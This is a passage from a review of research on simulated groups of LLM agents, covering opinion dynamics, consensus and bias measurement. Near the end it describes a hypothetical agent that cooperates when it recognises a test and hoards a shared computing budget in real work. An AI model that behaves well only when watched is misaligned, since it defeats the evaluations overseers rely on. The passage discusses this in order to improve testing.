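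To check that these changes weren't due to chance, the researchers shuffled the recorded opinion changes among the conversations 1,000 times and kept only the patterns that rarely appeared in the shuffled data. This test links a change to the opinions involved but doesn't identify the kind of bias. A Llama agent might be biased towards agreeing with any statement, or towards the specific view that it is the same ship. Asking about the opposite statement would separate the two, because an agent biased towards that view should disagree. The same group used the negative wording in earlier work and found that the effect depended heavily on the model.

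*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate a language model's pull towards its default view on a topic, towards agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and towards the agent that opened the conversation. It counts only what remains as interaction.

Another way to isolate bias is to calculate where the network alone would take the group. In a classical model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, and the group settles at

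c = Σ πᵢ xᵢ(0)

where xᵢ(0) is agent i's starting opinion and πᵢ is a weight set by its position in the network. If one central agent has a weight of 0.5 and starts at 1, and the others all start at 0, the group should settle at 0.5. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that agents usually did reach a consensus, and at the steady pace that such averaging produces, but not at the predicted opinion. The network's structure wasn't enough to explain where they ended up.

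Agents can also become more agreeable over a long conversation without being in a network. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), pairs of agents debated controversial topics. Their average score for agreeing with the previous message rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 by turns 18 to 20, while rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. In the same paper, conversations between two agents running on the same model settled into patterns specific to the model rather than to the topic. A higher agreement score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents came to accept the claim they were debating, because two agents that both reject a claim can become more agreeable by rejecting it together.

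### Studying agents for their own sake

Defenders of these simulations can reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply when the aim is to understand agents rather than people. A company that runs a thousand agents needs to know how they behave, whether or not people would behave the same way. Nasim and Fay take this position and treat groups of agents as artificial societies worth studying in their own right. The PIMMUR researchers partly accept it too, since their requirements exempt studies of whether a group of machines shows a given behaviour.

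The reply is strongest where groups of agents already make decisions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small biases in individual models can grow when agents influence one another, including when they recommend investments or judge answers. A biased recommendation can cost an investor money even if no human committee would have made it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* also treats the behaviour of such groups as a governance issue.

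The objection that agents are a poor likeness of people does not apply when a study draws conclusions only about agents. Such a study also doesn't need comparison with human data. Wu, Peng and colleagues warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models tend towards an "average persona" and so lack the variety of a human population. This is a serious flaw in a model of voters, but it may be accurate in a study of AI agents, because operators often run many copies of one model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

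Leading prompts remain a problem. If agents spread a false story because of an instruction to show confirmation bias, the result measures how well they follow instructions. It would be useful to an operator who planned to deploy the same prompt, but it isn't evidence that a group develops the bias without the instruction.

Whether agents recognise a test matters at least as much for safety as it does for social science. An agent that recognises a public goods game may contribute because textbooks discuss cooperation, then hoard a shared computing budget at work. Researchers could test for this by giving agents the same payoffs disguised as an ordinary task. The exemption in *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore seems too broad. The paper explains that minimal control and unawareness concern whether behaviour comes from the agents or from outside. That question arises whatever the agents are supposed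 to represent.

The reply also doesn't justify leaving out a baseline. It depends on the claim that a bias appears only in groups, which a study can't support unless it also ran the agents alone.
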